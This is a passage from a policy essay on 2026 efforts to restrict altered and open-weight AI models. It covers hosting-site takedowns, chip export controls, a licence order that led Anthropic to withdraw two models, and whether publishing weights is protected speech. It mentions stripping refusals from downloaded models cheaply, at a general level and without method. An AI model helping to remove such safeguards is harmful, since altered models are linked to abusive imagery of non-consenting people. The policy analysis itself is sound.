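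Hosting sites are the most direct target for restrictions on altered models, because people publish thousands of them there. Hugging Face was asked in a letter of 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress (2026), how many tools on its site could make intimate images of people without their consent, and how many it had removed. The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools used.

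Hugging Face has more control over such a tool than over a downloadable model, because it can shut down a tool that runs on its site. Deleting a set of weights doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded, but it would make altered models harder for casual users to find, and those users are probably responsible for much of the abusive imagery. Deletion would matter less to someone planning a serious attack, who would have more reason to search.

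The site also has to tell harmful uploads from legitimate ones. Researchers study models without refusals, and investigators like Hugging Face's own may need them. A rule against all altered models would block legitimate uploads too, and a rule against harmful purposes would require the site to judge each publisher's or user's intent.

Restricting access to computing power hinders the training of new models more than it hinders tampering with existing ones. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported that on 16 November the administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent such chips in foreign data centres without importing them. If the rules work, Chinese developers will find it harder to train powerful new models, whether or not they publish the weights.

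The rules cannot affect Kimi K3 or other weights already in circulation. They would also be a poor way to detect safeguard removal. A few thousand dollars' worth of computing is an ordinary bill for a small software company, so a cloud provider could not tell from the amount alone that a customer was removing refusals. The provider would have to examine what customers did with rented machines, which would considerably reduce their privacy, and an attacker who owned suitable hardware could avoid this monitoring altogether.

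The government's most forceful use of export controls in 2026 was against hosted models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for customers worldwide. Six days later, Rep. Sam Liccardo's office announced that four House members had asked the department to explain its legal authority and technical evidence (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

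This was the strongest demonstration so far that hosting lets a government withdraw a model from the whole world almost at once, which it could never do with Kimi K3. It also gave customers a good reason to want their own weights, because companies that had built their businesses on either model lost access through a decision they had no part in. The five senators warned that more such disruptions would lead companies and governments to adopt Chinese models as a precaution, and then the safeguards around American models would protect less of what people use.

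### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American law restricting the publication of weights might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, as some commenters told NTIA in 2024. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. The argument for protection is that publishing weights, like publishing a paper or computer code, shares something that other researchers study and build on. The argument against it is that nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an author's ideas, and most people download weights to run the model.

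The question matters more for some proposals than others. A ban on Chinese models in federal systems is fairly safe legally, because the government can usually choose which software its own agencies run. A requirement to pass a test before publishing is more vulnerable, because American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that make people get permission to speak. Amodei's mandatory testing could become such a rule for open models if developers could not publish models that failed. Developers of hosted models would have a weaker objection, since they sell a service and do not publish their weights.

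Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. Such protections would favour narrow rules with clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal. Under them, a regulator that had fine-tuned a model for harm and measured what the model could do would have a much stronger case for stopping publication than one that could show only that the model's refusals were easy to remove.
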